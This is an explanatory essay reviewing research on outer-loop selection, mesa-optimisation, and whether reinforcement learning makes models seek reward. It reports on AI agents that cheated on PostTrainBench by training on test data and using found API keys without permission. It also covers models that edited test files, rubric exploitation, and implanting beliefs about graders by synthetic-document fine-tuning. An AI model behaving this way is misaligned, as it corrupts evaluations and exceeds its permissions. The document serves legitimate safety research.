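
Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. Each learner has its own copy of the environment and moves to a different copy after each round. A learner that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. Cooperation then lowers a learner's own rank and raises a rival's, so it gives the learner no advantage in the outer loop.

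This brought undesired behaviour close to its level without an outer loop in both tests. It worked less well with ten learners and a comparison after every round, where policies still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also kept the Q-learning agents from ever cooperating more than half the time.

The method needs roughly interchangeable environments, which a recommender may not have. If the users in one environment have become mostly sports fans and those in another mostly people who follow politics, a learner adapted to the first will do badly in the second.

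### The recommender simulation

Krueger and colleagues built a crude model of such a service, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, and a small neural network predicts which type of article the reader will click and puts that type at the top. Seeing the top article increases the reader's interest in that type. Readers also become more likely to return if they were interested in what they saw, so some types of reader gradually make up most of the audience.

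The researchers trained 20 recommenders in parallel, with and without an outer loop that replaced the less accurate ones with copies of the more accurate ones every ten steps. They repeated the experiment 20 times with matching random starts. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but the readership and the readers' interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. Its main effect was to hamper learning when there was no outer loop.

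Because the outer loop produced more accurate recommenders, Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those trained with the outer loop changed readers more than those trained without it only when accuracy was above about 60%. Below that level, they changed readers less. The researchers infer that only fairly accurate recommenders could exploit the incentive.

That reading is possible, but accuracy is partly a result of the change, since a more uniform readership is easier to predict. Matching recommenders by accuracy therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the outer loop well. Recommendations also change readers by design in the simulation, so the experiment tests only whether an outer loop increases the change. The pattern held as long as the readership began roughly evenly mixed and changed faster than individual readers' interests did.

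### What a one-parameter policy can show

The game is better evidence because its policy has only one parameter and no input. The policy can't represent a grader, a reward or another round, so reward-seeking can't explain why it cooperates. An outer loop can therefore favour behaviour that does better over a longer horizon without producing a policy that plans over that horizon. This supports faul_sname's side of the argument about stamp collectors, at least for simple policies.

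The result also means that a developer can't make a system myopic just by setting its discount factor to zero. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the choice of training algorithm helps determine how a learner improves its score, even if the scoring rule never changes.

The result is much weaker evidence about large models. The researchers designed the tests so that the longer-term strategy was very easy to find, because otherwise a learner might miss it through lack of ability. A language model's opportunities to give up reward now for a better evaluation later are probably much harder to find by chance. A network that can represent its grader might respond to the same selection by becoming a reward-seeker or, like the small policy, by acquiring a narrow habit, and an experiment with one parameter can't show which.

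The outer loop also applied unusually strong selection. It could compare up to 1,000 policies and replace a fifth of them after one round of play, whereas nobody trains a thousand copies of a frontier language model this way.

### How much selection developers apply

In practice, people carry out most outer loops. Developers tune learning rates, redesign rewards and choose which *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved partway through training, to release. The strength of this selection can be estimated in bits, where each bit halves the set of possibilities. Picking the best of N runs gives at most log₂ N bits, so picking the best of 100 gives at most about 6.6.

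This limits how far one choice can favour a rare trait. If a trait appears by chance in a share p of runs, the chance that the selected run has it is at most

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

even if the trait guarantees the top score. For a trait that appears in one run in a thousand, choosing the best of 100 raises the probability from 0.1% to at most 9.5%. A common trait is another matter. One that appears in a tenth of runs and guarantees the top score will almost certainly be in the winner.

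Few traits guarantee that a run scores best, because scores also vary for other reasons. Suppose that 10 of 100 runs have a habit that raises their average score by half a standard deviation, and that scores otherwise follow a normal distribution. The best run then has the habit about 27% of the time. Choosing the best run makes the habit 2.7 times as likely, which is about 1.4 bits of selection, compared with the maximum of 6.6 bits from choosing one run out of 100. Choosing among checkpoints of a single run usually provides even fewer bits, because the checkpoints resemble one another.

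Repeated selection is much stronger. In population-based training, a policy that always ranks in the top fifth is copied once per round on average, so its numbers double each round until its copies fill the top fifth. Starting as one policy in 1,000, it could take over the population in about 12 rounds. Commercial model development also repeats selection, because each generation inherits data and training methods from the last, but over far fewer rounds.

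The count in bits leaves out what developers know. An engineer can read a model's outputs, work out what went wrong and rewrite the reward accordingly, rather than choosing at random from a list of rewards. A small change to the reward, such as the one bit needed to reverse its sign, can also have a large effect because gradient descent applies it over many thousands of episodes.

### People as outer optimisers

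Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by manual trial and error. The researchers suspected that such rewards were often *overfit*, meaning that they worked well with one learning algorithm and its settings but worse than some alternative reward across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

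Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions in a version of the hungry-and-thirsty grid from Singh, Lewis and Barto's search for a reward function. They ranked the functions by the designer's measure, the number of steps without hunger, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07. Changing the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 gave a correlation of 0.11.

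Noise probably lowered those correlations somewhat, since each score was an average over only ten agents. But some differences were much too large for noise to explain. One function gave the agent −1 in three of the four states and 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty. In 1,000 further trials, the function's average score was between about 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8, and between about 5,000 and 20,000 with 0.99.

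Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people, mostly graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning, an hour to train the best agent they could on this task. Participants could change the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from the designer's measure, but 97% of participants added rewards of their own. They tried an average of 4.1 reward functions each. If they had only been choosing among these, each person's choice would amount to about two bits of information.

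Of the 22 participants who tried more than one function and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit it. Booth and colleagues counted a function as overfit if another one the participant had tried did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant tried a function that scored 138,092 with DDQN, a standard algorithm, then submitted another that scored 1,031 with it. A participant who simply chose badly would also meet this criterion, so the 68% may overstate overfitting in the strict sense.

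The other, more worrying finding is that 53% of participants submitted a reward function that favoured the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts of the grid, even for an agent that planned almost perfectly. The usual mistake was to score each state by how good it seemed and forget that rewards add up. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, because not being thirsty is good, but the best policy under that reward was to stay at the water and drink forever.

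These intelligent designers worked on a tiny problem with a known correct answer. Their outer loop changed behaviour a great deal in very few trials, often in a direction they did not intend.

### AI agents as outer optimisers

AI agents can now do this work themselves. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a base language model, a benchmark, one graphics processor, internet access and ten hours. Each agent had to build its own training process to raise the model's score on the benchmark. It could choose the data, method and settings, and try again as often as time allowed. The rules forbade training on the benchmark's test questions or submitting a different model.

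The official instruction-tuned versions of the base models scored 51.1%, and the models the agents trained generally did worse. But GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a small Gemma model that scored 89% on one test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own tuned version. The agents in the study date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones are much more capable.

Some agents raised the score by breaking the rules. *PostTrainBench* reports that they trained on test questions, downloaded models that others had already tuned, and used access keys they had found to generate training data from a commercial model without permission. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most violations, with 12 flags in 84 runs, mostly on a coding benchmark. Kimi K2.5 contaminated its training data in the widest variety of ways, across four benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no flags for contamination.

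Here the outer optimiser did the reward hacking. A model trained on the test questions has only learned from the data it was given, and may never cheat. Someone checking the finished model for dishonest behaviour could easily find none, even though the score used to choose it would be invalid.

*PostTrainBench* resets flagged runs to the base model's score. *To Train or To Game* (2026), a commentary on the benchmark, calls this an after-the-fact correction and blames the design, which rewards a higher score but checks imperfectly how the agent got it. The design surely contributes, but Gemini had no contamination flags under the same design and rules, so the agents' dispositions must account for some of the difference between agents.

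The benchmark doesn't require reinforcement learning. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out in *Agent^2 RL-Bench* that imitating good examples is enough to do well on existing tests of this kind. They built six tasks to test whether agents can design and run complete reinforcement learning processes. An agent that can do this controls the reward as well as the data, so it has another way to change what the trained model does.

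### Outer loops that revise the grader

An outer loop can also counter reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model with rewards based on another model's answers to questions about each solution. At first the trained model got better at reasoning. Later its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that led the evaluator to answer "Yes".

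Stopping training at the checkpoint with the best accuracy on separate questions avoids the collapse. This is the simplest form of outer loop, and it helps because its score is better than the inner loop's reward, but it does not repair the evaluator. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 1% of the prompts was enough to prevent the collapse.

Other methods revise the grader during training. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meta Policy Optimization, in which a policy learns from the scores of a reward model, a language model that follows a written prompt. A third model, the meta-reward model, rewrites that prompt throughout training. The aim is to close loopholes as the policy finds them and to save people from writing long scoring instructions by hand.

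*EvoRS* (2026), a later paper on reward systems that change during training, points out that a fixed grader may be accurate on a given set of answers and still become unreliable as the policy starts to produce different ones. The grader's accuracy therefore needs checking on the policy's current answers.

But a changing grader needs some check on its accuracy. Wang and colleagues warn that the policy and the grader may adapt to each other until they produce a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. They also cite evidence that self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable grader without external human preference data.

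The outer objective can go wrong in the same way. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a system that rewrites the guidance for generating tasks and scoring rubrics, while an adversary writes answers meant to exploit the rubrics. One natural goal is to reduce the adversary's lead over honest answers. In an invented example, exploitative answers score 95 and honest ones 60. A stricter rubric could narrow the gap by lowering the 95, but a much easier one could also narrow it by raising the 60 to 90, and the exploit would work as well as before. The paper identifies this problem and changes the objective to account for it. Fixed code also sets the number of criteria in each rubric and their points, so the optimiser can't change either.

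### A model that sets its own reward

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, October 2026) removed the outside grader. Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, rated each of its own answers from 0 to 9 with no criteria, and this rating served as the answer's reward. Most of the 2,400 prompts were moral dilemmas or questions about the model itself, such as whether it had feelings. The training algorithm compared 16 answers to each prompt and reinforced those with higher ratings. The model was rewarded for the rating step only if it produced a valid number, so training did not directly encourage generous ratings.

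Zhong ran this 60 times for 600 steps each, with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order. Half the runs used a neutral request for a grade, and the other half used one that told the model it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. All 60 models ended up somewhat different. Some claimed feelings, one became a Party loyalist and another produced strings of hyphenated words. In one run, the model learned to describe its answer as a complete, well-structured draft worth full marks, which is reward hacking where the same model writes and grades the answer.

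Zhong calls this a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. Many of the trained models also answered "Yes" to almost any question, which makes their claims to be conscious hard to interpret. The experiment had no outer loop, because nobody compared the runs and kept the best. It does show how much variety one training recipe can produce when nothing outside the model fixes the reward. Choosing one of the 60 would supply less than six bits of selection, but would determine whether the released model identified itself as Llama-3 or as the Guardian Angel of China.

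## Do trained networks run optimisation of their own?

The policy in Krueger's game had one parameter and no input, so it could not have compared options before acting. Larger networks have the capacity to do so. A network is a mesa-optimiser if it searches among options using a criterion it represents internally. To show that a network does this, researchers need evidence that it represents the options, such as several routes through a maze, that it ranks them internally, and that its actions change to match when researchers alter the options or the ranking.

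Rules of thumb can produce the same behaviour as a search, so researchers examine a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it runs. They often use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to read one fact, such as the next move, from the activations. But a probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. To check whether the network uses what the probe finds, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

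A network could pass all these tests without being misaligned. It might search using a criterion supplied with each task and have no stable goal, or it might have a stable goal that matches its training objective. It therefore matters whether the researchers in each experiment found search, a stable goal, or a goal that differs from the training objective.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

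Language models are *transformers*, networks that process text as a sequence of small pieces called tokens and use attention layers to pass information between them. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the attention layers learn from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning, by running gradient descent on a second, much smaller model that exists only in the activations.

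Suppose the prompt contains N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the task is to predict y for a new input x*. One ordinary method is to fit a line y = wx by gradient descent on the loss

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i - y_i)^2$$

Starting from w = 0, one step with learning rate η gives a new weight w₁ and a prediction:

$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i, \qquad w_1 x^* = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i x^*$$

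An attention layer computes a key k and a value v for each example, and a query q for the token it is updating. In *linear* attention, which leaves out a normalising step called softmax, the layer multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query, adds up the results and scales the total by a learned factor P:

$$P\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,(k_i q)$$

If training sets kᵢ = xᵢ, vᵢ = yᵢ, q = x* and P = η/N, the two formulas are identical. The layer then outputs what the line would predict after one gradient step, although no weight in the network has changed.

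For example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow y = 2x. With η = 0.2, one step raises w from 0 to 1, so for x* = 3 the layer predicts 3 instead of the correct 6. In von Oswald's construction, the layer also subtracts the line's prediction from each y, leaving 1 and 2. Each further identical layer takes another step by fitting the remainders, so a second layer raises w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5.

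This proves only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, the researchers trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems, each with a new random rule and ten examples. Its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step. After rescaling, they averaged its weights with the hand-built ones. The loss stayed the same, which is good evidence that the two run the same algorithm. Networks with several layers did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer, and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step.

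Those networks trained specifically to solve regression problems from examples, so it is less surprising that they learned a method for it. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, instead trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence of vectors s₁, s₂ and so on. A new random rule generated each sequence, so memorising old rules was no help. The researchers proposed that the networks predict by minimising

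$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

where the matrix Φ is a model, held in the activations, that predicts each item from the one before it. Probes supported this account. The first layer joined neighbouring items into pairs, as the method requires, and predictions of the next item that probes read from later layers improved with depth. The errors of networks with three and seven layers also fell almost exactly as those of three or seven steps of the proposed optimiser did. The researchers had tuned that optimiser to predict well, not to imitate the networks.

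Gradient descent counts as a search under Hubinger's definition, but these networks compute only the change that would reduce the loss. They never compute the loss itself or compare two candidate models.

### Whether language models learn this way

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) accept that transformers can run gradient descent in context. They doubt that language models do, because these models train on natural text rather than neat series of questions and answers to a single problem.

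Researchers tested LLaMa-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on four text classification datasets. They either put up to eight examples in its prompt or fine-tuned it on the same examples by gradient descent. They then compared the ten tokens to which each version gave the highest probability. The prompted and fine-tuned versions shared fewer of these tokens than did two prompted versions given the examples in different orders.

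The order of the examples in the prompt was a problem for the theory. It affected LLaMA's predictions, but it makes no difference to ordinary gradient descent, which averages over all the examples. Some variants of gradient descent do depend on order, but the two that Shen and colleagues tried were much less sensitive to it than in-context learning.

Another of their objections, about sparsity, is weaker. In the hand-built solution, more than 99.99% of the numbers in two of the weight matrices would be zero, and LLaMa's matrices are far less sparse. But only certain products of the matrices have to match, as von Oswald's 2022 paper had already pointed out, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product.

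The experiments make it unlikely that learning from a prompt is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. They are less informative about gradient descent on a small model inside the activations, because nobody knows which part of LLaMa to fine-tune for a fair comparison. Shen and colleagues tried one set of weights in a middle layer and one in a deep layer and got similar results, but could not try every part. They conclude that the equivalence is an open hypothesis. Von Oswald and colleagues limited their 2022 findings to small transformers and simple regression, and called the 2023 networks a toy model.

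### Plans in a box-pushing network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Playing well therefore requires planning ahead, and programmers usually write a search algorithm to do this.

The DRC, a network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, has no built-in search and learns by model-free reinforcement learning. It keeps a list of numbers in memory for each square of the board, and its three layers update these lists three times before each move. The network solved more levels when the researchers made it wait before its first move, which suggested that it was planning, though this evidence was only behavioural.

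In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the agent's plan by training probes on the numbers its network stored for each square. The probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They did far better than probes that received only the board. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew from both ends and became more accurate when the agent had extra time.

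To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long way for the agent to reach the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long way to push one box. They then altered the agent's memory by adding the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Interventions in the last layer succeeded in 98.8% of the agent-route levels and 80.6% of the box-route levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random patterns of similar size.

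This is strong evidence that the stored routes guide behaviour. The evidence that the network *evaluates* them is weaker, because it consists of examples. In one, the plan first follows an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then switches to a longer one.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran similar tests on hard levels from a standard collection in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Changing the planned direction of a box changed what the agent did 49.3% of the time. Many failures came from directions that would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted the test as a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5%.

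The agent also apparently learned in training to give up some reward for more time to plan. It sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level, although it lost 0.1 points for every step. During these circles, its plan improved about 60% faster than at comparable moments. Making the agent wait six steps before moving removed about three-quarters of the early circles.

Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They found no sign that the network held several plans at once, and a probe for the value of each plan failed.

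### How the network builds a plan

Many of the same researchers reached a different conclusion a year later by studying the network's weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that particular numbers in the memory, which they call *path channels*, each stand for moving in one direction from a square. The network makes a plan in four steps:

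1. It activates path channels next to the boxes and the targets, which gives it the beginnings of several routes.
2. It extends each route by about one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It continues straight ahead unless something is in the way.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a blocked route and weaken it until another route can take over.
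4. Where two routes would move a box in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

The researchers confirmed several of these steps by disrupting them. When they cut the connections through which two routes suppress each other, both routes stayed active. When they replaced the negative values near walls with positive ones in one level, the network planned a route straight through the wall. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The researchers found the same main structures in four more networks they had trained separately.

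This is much closer to a search than what the 2024 evidence showed. The network represents competing routes at once, compares their strengths and acts on the strongest. If a route's strength serves as its value, that may explain why the earlier probe found no separate value. The finding also supports gwern's point, in the argument about Turner's essay, that a model-free algorithm can train a network that plans.

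### Look-ahead in a chess network

The Sokoban networks are small, with about 1.3 million parameters, and researchers trained some of them specifically to study planning. Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess engine built to win games. Like AlphaZero, it combines a neural network with a hand-written search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed that search and asked whether the 109-million-parameter network, which picks a move in a single pass, looks ahead by itself.

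*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* uses 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should contain information about the rook's move before it chooses the knight's.

The researchers tested this with *activation patching*. They made a slightly altered copy of each position, with a different best move, and ran Leela on both. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original and measured how much less probable the correct first move became. In the tenth layer, patching the square on which the *third* move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching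 the most influential of the 61 squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average.

One small component of the network often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that single connection to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. This did more damage than removing the component's other 4,095 connections together. A probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

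Jenner and colleagues selected these puzzles to make look-ahead likely, and do not claim that Leela uses it in every position. The effects were also weaker where Black's reply did not land on the same square as White's first move. The experiments show that the network represents a good line of play and uses it, but not that it compares that line with others, which a search would require. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, partly filled this gap with evidence that Leela considers several sequences of moves and can process information up to seven moves ahead. The extent of this look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

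A network can also look ahead without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner's tests on what it calls "forgotten" puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead fails in them or works normally but is overridden. It concludes that the chess-playing network's learned priors override the look-ahead. Finding search in a network is therefore not enough to predict its behaviour.

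### Planning in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, but may prepare for a later word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count this as planning only if an internal representation in the model both causes a particular word or idea to appear later and shapes the text before it to fit. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, not "a".

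A study of Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters found that the models that planned had features that represented the coming word and caused the model to choose "an" before it. The ability grew with size, and models with 4 to 8 billion parameters had only the beginnings of it. When the models completed rhyming couplets, they often chose a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

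*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a language model where a probe can read a plan from places where changing the activations changes the text. According to the paper, earlier work established that some models contain information suitable for planning, but not where that information sits as the model runs or whether it moves.

Preparing for one word is much simpler than comparing several courses of action. Hanna and Ameisen's results can be explained without assuming that the model holds rival words and ranks them. However, their largest model is small by current standards, and planning increased with size throughout the range they tested.

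Models that reason step by step in writing are a different case. Suppose a coding agent writes down two possible repairs, works out that one would fail a test and chooses the other. Its notes contain the options, the criterion and the choice. As with best-of-n sampling, the answer depends on what counts as the system. The model and its notes together have carried out a search, even if the computation that produces each token contains none.

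Reinforcement learning can strengthen this kind of reasoning. Bush and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to correct its own reasoning mainly through such training. If the notes count as part of the system, it seems reasonable to call the result learned optimisation, but one would still have to check that the notes affect the answer. If someone edits the notes to show the other repair passing the test and the agent still makes the same choice, the written comparison did not determine that choice.

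The criterion may also come from the user. If an agent searches for a way to pass the tests because the prompt asked it to, it has shown that it can optimise for a goal it was given, but it may have no lasting goal of its own. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2025 that modern AI agents appear to reason, but that whether they internally optimise a goal is unresolved.

### From a search to a goal

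The table lists what each study of trained networks supports.

| Study | The network searches | It has a stable goal of its own | The goal differs from the training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Oswald and colleagues (2022, 2023) | Yes, if gradient steps on an internal model count | It always fits a model to the data so far, but pursues nothing in the outside world | No, though the 2023 networks fit the wrong pairs on a new kind of task |
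| Bush and colleagues | Partly: plans guide its actions, but the evidence that it evaluates them is a set of examples | Not tested | Not tested |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) | Plans guide its actions, but the researchers found no search | Not tested | Not tested |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) | Yes, among competing routes | Some evidence, within one game | Weak evidence |
| Jenner and colleagues | Partly: it looks ahead along a good line | Not tested | Not tested |
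| Cruz | Closer to yes, since it considers several lines | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hanna and Ameisen | No, only preparation for a later word | Not tested | Not tested |

Von Oswald and colleagues saw the wrong pairs in the first row when they gave regression problems to their sequence-predicting networks. The networks had learned to pair every item with the next, which was right for the training sequences. Given a list of separate questions and answers, they also paired each answer with the next question. They still learned from the examples, but less well than they could have. This resembles goal misgeneralisation on a tiny scale.

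Taufeeque and colleagues make the much stronger claim that their 2025 results settle whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist, and that the Sokoban network is one. They treat the strength of its path channels as a learned value function, which they argue differs harmlessly from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but a route's strength does not depend on its length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects a box to a target sooner.

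To demonstrate this, they gave the network a level with a 13-step route and a 7-step route, and set its memory so that each route was missing two squares. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter was missing two, it chose the shorter.

The experiment clearly shows how the network chooses a route, but it is weaker evidence that the network has a different goal. The network could take the first workable route and still have the goal of finding a short one, and in normal play its method does tend to find short routes. The two routes also started on equal terms only because the researchers had drawn most of each in advance.

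Two results give some reason to call getting boxes onto targets a stable goal. Bush's agent still formed plans in levels with extra boxes and targets, and Taufeeque's network solved some levels much larger than those in training. But none of these levels separated the targets from something that had always accompanied them in training. Langosco and colleagues made that kind of separation when they moved the coin.

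The network may not have a single criterion. Besides choosing moves, it estimates future reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably does this by counting the squares in its plan. If so, the length of a route affects the estimate but not the choice between routes. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's critic assigned value to the end wall, while its policy moved right.

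## Does reinforcement learning teach models to follow the grader?

Researchers could trace plans through a Sokoban network with 1.3 million parameters, but nobody can yet identify a large language model's motives from its weights. Højmark and colleagues therefore tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader and measuring how far its behaviour followed the new belief. If reinforcement learning had given the model only habits, the new belief should make little difference.

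### Implanting a belief

A reward-seeker can look exactly like a model that does what its developers intend, so a test needs a case where the grader and someone else prefer different things. The obvious test is a prompt in which the grader prefers one thing and the user another, but models can recognise this as a test. One model in Højmark and colleagues' trials appeared loyal to the users, but it chose their preference because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code in the users' style.

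The researchers instead used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which changes a model's beliefs by training it on invented texts. It has four steps:

1. The researchers describe a world in which the belief is true. In one such world, OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher marks to a particular coding style.
2. A language model extracts individual facts from the description.
3. The same language model expands these facts into about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, internal memos, news articles and academic papers.
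4. The researchers fine-tune the model under test to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining.

The documents describe what each party wants but never how AI models respond. If they described AI responses, the model could imitate the AIs it had read about, and a change in its behaviour would not be evidence about its motives.

Most of the tests used three choices in Python programming that have no right answer. A program can build a list in a single expression, called a list comprehension, or step by step in a for-loop. It can put text in single or double quotes. It can catch errors and carry on, or stop at the first one. The documents described which options the grader, users of AI coding tools and OpenAI's leadership preferred, and which options a fictional European law favoured. The law was a control, since a model has little reason to follow it while coding.

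### The grader gap

At first the researchers implanted one preference at a time and checked whether the model adopted it. This test failed even on models they had trained to please one particular party. For example, they took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents saying that European law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that aimed only to help its users could assume that they shared the grader's taste.

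Højmark and colleagues solved this by making two parties disagree. They train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader G prefers a feature f, such as comprehensions, while another party D prefers the opposite, ¬f. They train a second copy on the reverse. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies use the feature:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(f \mid G{:}\,f,\; D{:}\,\neg f) \;-\; \text{rate}(f \mid G{:}\,\neg f,\; D{:}\,f)$$

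The part after each bar gives the preferences that the copy learned for the two parties.

Suppose copy A learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, while copy B learns the reverse. The table gives invented rates for four kinds of model.

| What the model does | Comprehensions in copy A | Comprehensions in copy B | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
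| Follows the users | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| Ignores both | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Writes more comprehensions after reading so much about them | 75% | 75% | 0 |

The last row shows why the method needs two copies. If we looked only at copy A, it would seem to follow its grader, but copy B changes in the same direction even though its grader prefers loops. The disagreement between the parties deals with the other problem, because a model that believes its users prefer loops can't be writing comprehensions to serve them.

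When averaging across several features, the researchers convert each rate to log-odds before subtracting. A rise from 50% to 60% is then a gap of 0.41, while a rise from 90% to 99% is a gap of 2.40 because the odds grow far more. This keeps a strong effect from looking small when the model already used the feature nearly all the time.

The results could still be biased if the documents about the grader happen to be more convincing than those about users, because every model would then seem to favour the grader. The researchers matched the number of documents and the amount of text for each party, but they acknowledge that they can't exclude subtler differences. Such a bias would be the same for two versions of a model given the same documents, so a change in the gap from one version to the other is better evidence than the size of any single gap.

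### Tests on models with a known disposition

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models trained to please a known party, because nobody knows in advance what o3 is trying to please. They fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, so that one would please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy favoured the party it had learned to please. On comprehensions, the grader-pleasing copy favoured the grader over the user by 81 points.

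The method did less well with the user-pleasing copy, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of coding tasks. The researchers blame the copy rather than the method, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and separate checks had found that this copy learned its role least reliably of the three. The copy's gaps still moved towards the user compared with the original model's. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the test detected changes better than it identified which party a model favours overall.

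Reward-hacking models provided a harder test because the researchers had not trained them. Redwood Research had used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, on coding tasks with automatic tests, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader on comprehensions rose from 33 points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi. These results are consistent with Redwood's earlier observation that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi and wrote about it more openly.

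This is among the best evidence that learning to hack can change more than one habit. The documents never mentioned test files, and a habit of editing test files wouldn't explain why a model switches between comprehensions and loops to match the grader's preference. The Kimi result is weaker because its gaps on one set of tasks were small or negative, with wide uncertainty, and because the documents concerned OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from another company.

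### The o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3. The run trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so these were not the versions that OpenAI released. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each checkpoint for every combination of the three features, the six pairs of parties and the two directions of disagreement, for 36 copies per checkpoint and 144 in all. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

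As training went on, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader over each of the other three parties. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. For each pairing with the grader, the researchers estimated a probability of 1.000, to three decimal places, that the average gap had grown between the earliest and latest checkpoints.

That figure is the average over all 14 sets of tasks, and the sets differed. The rise was large and fairly steady on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise. On longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, the gap clearly grew for some pairings, but for others the change was uncertain or slightly negative. The researchers don't know why. Perhaps the models thought less about graders on these tasks, or recalled the implanted beliefs less often.

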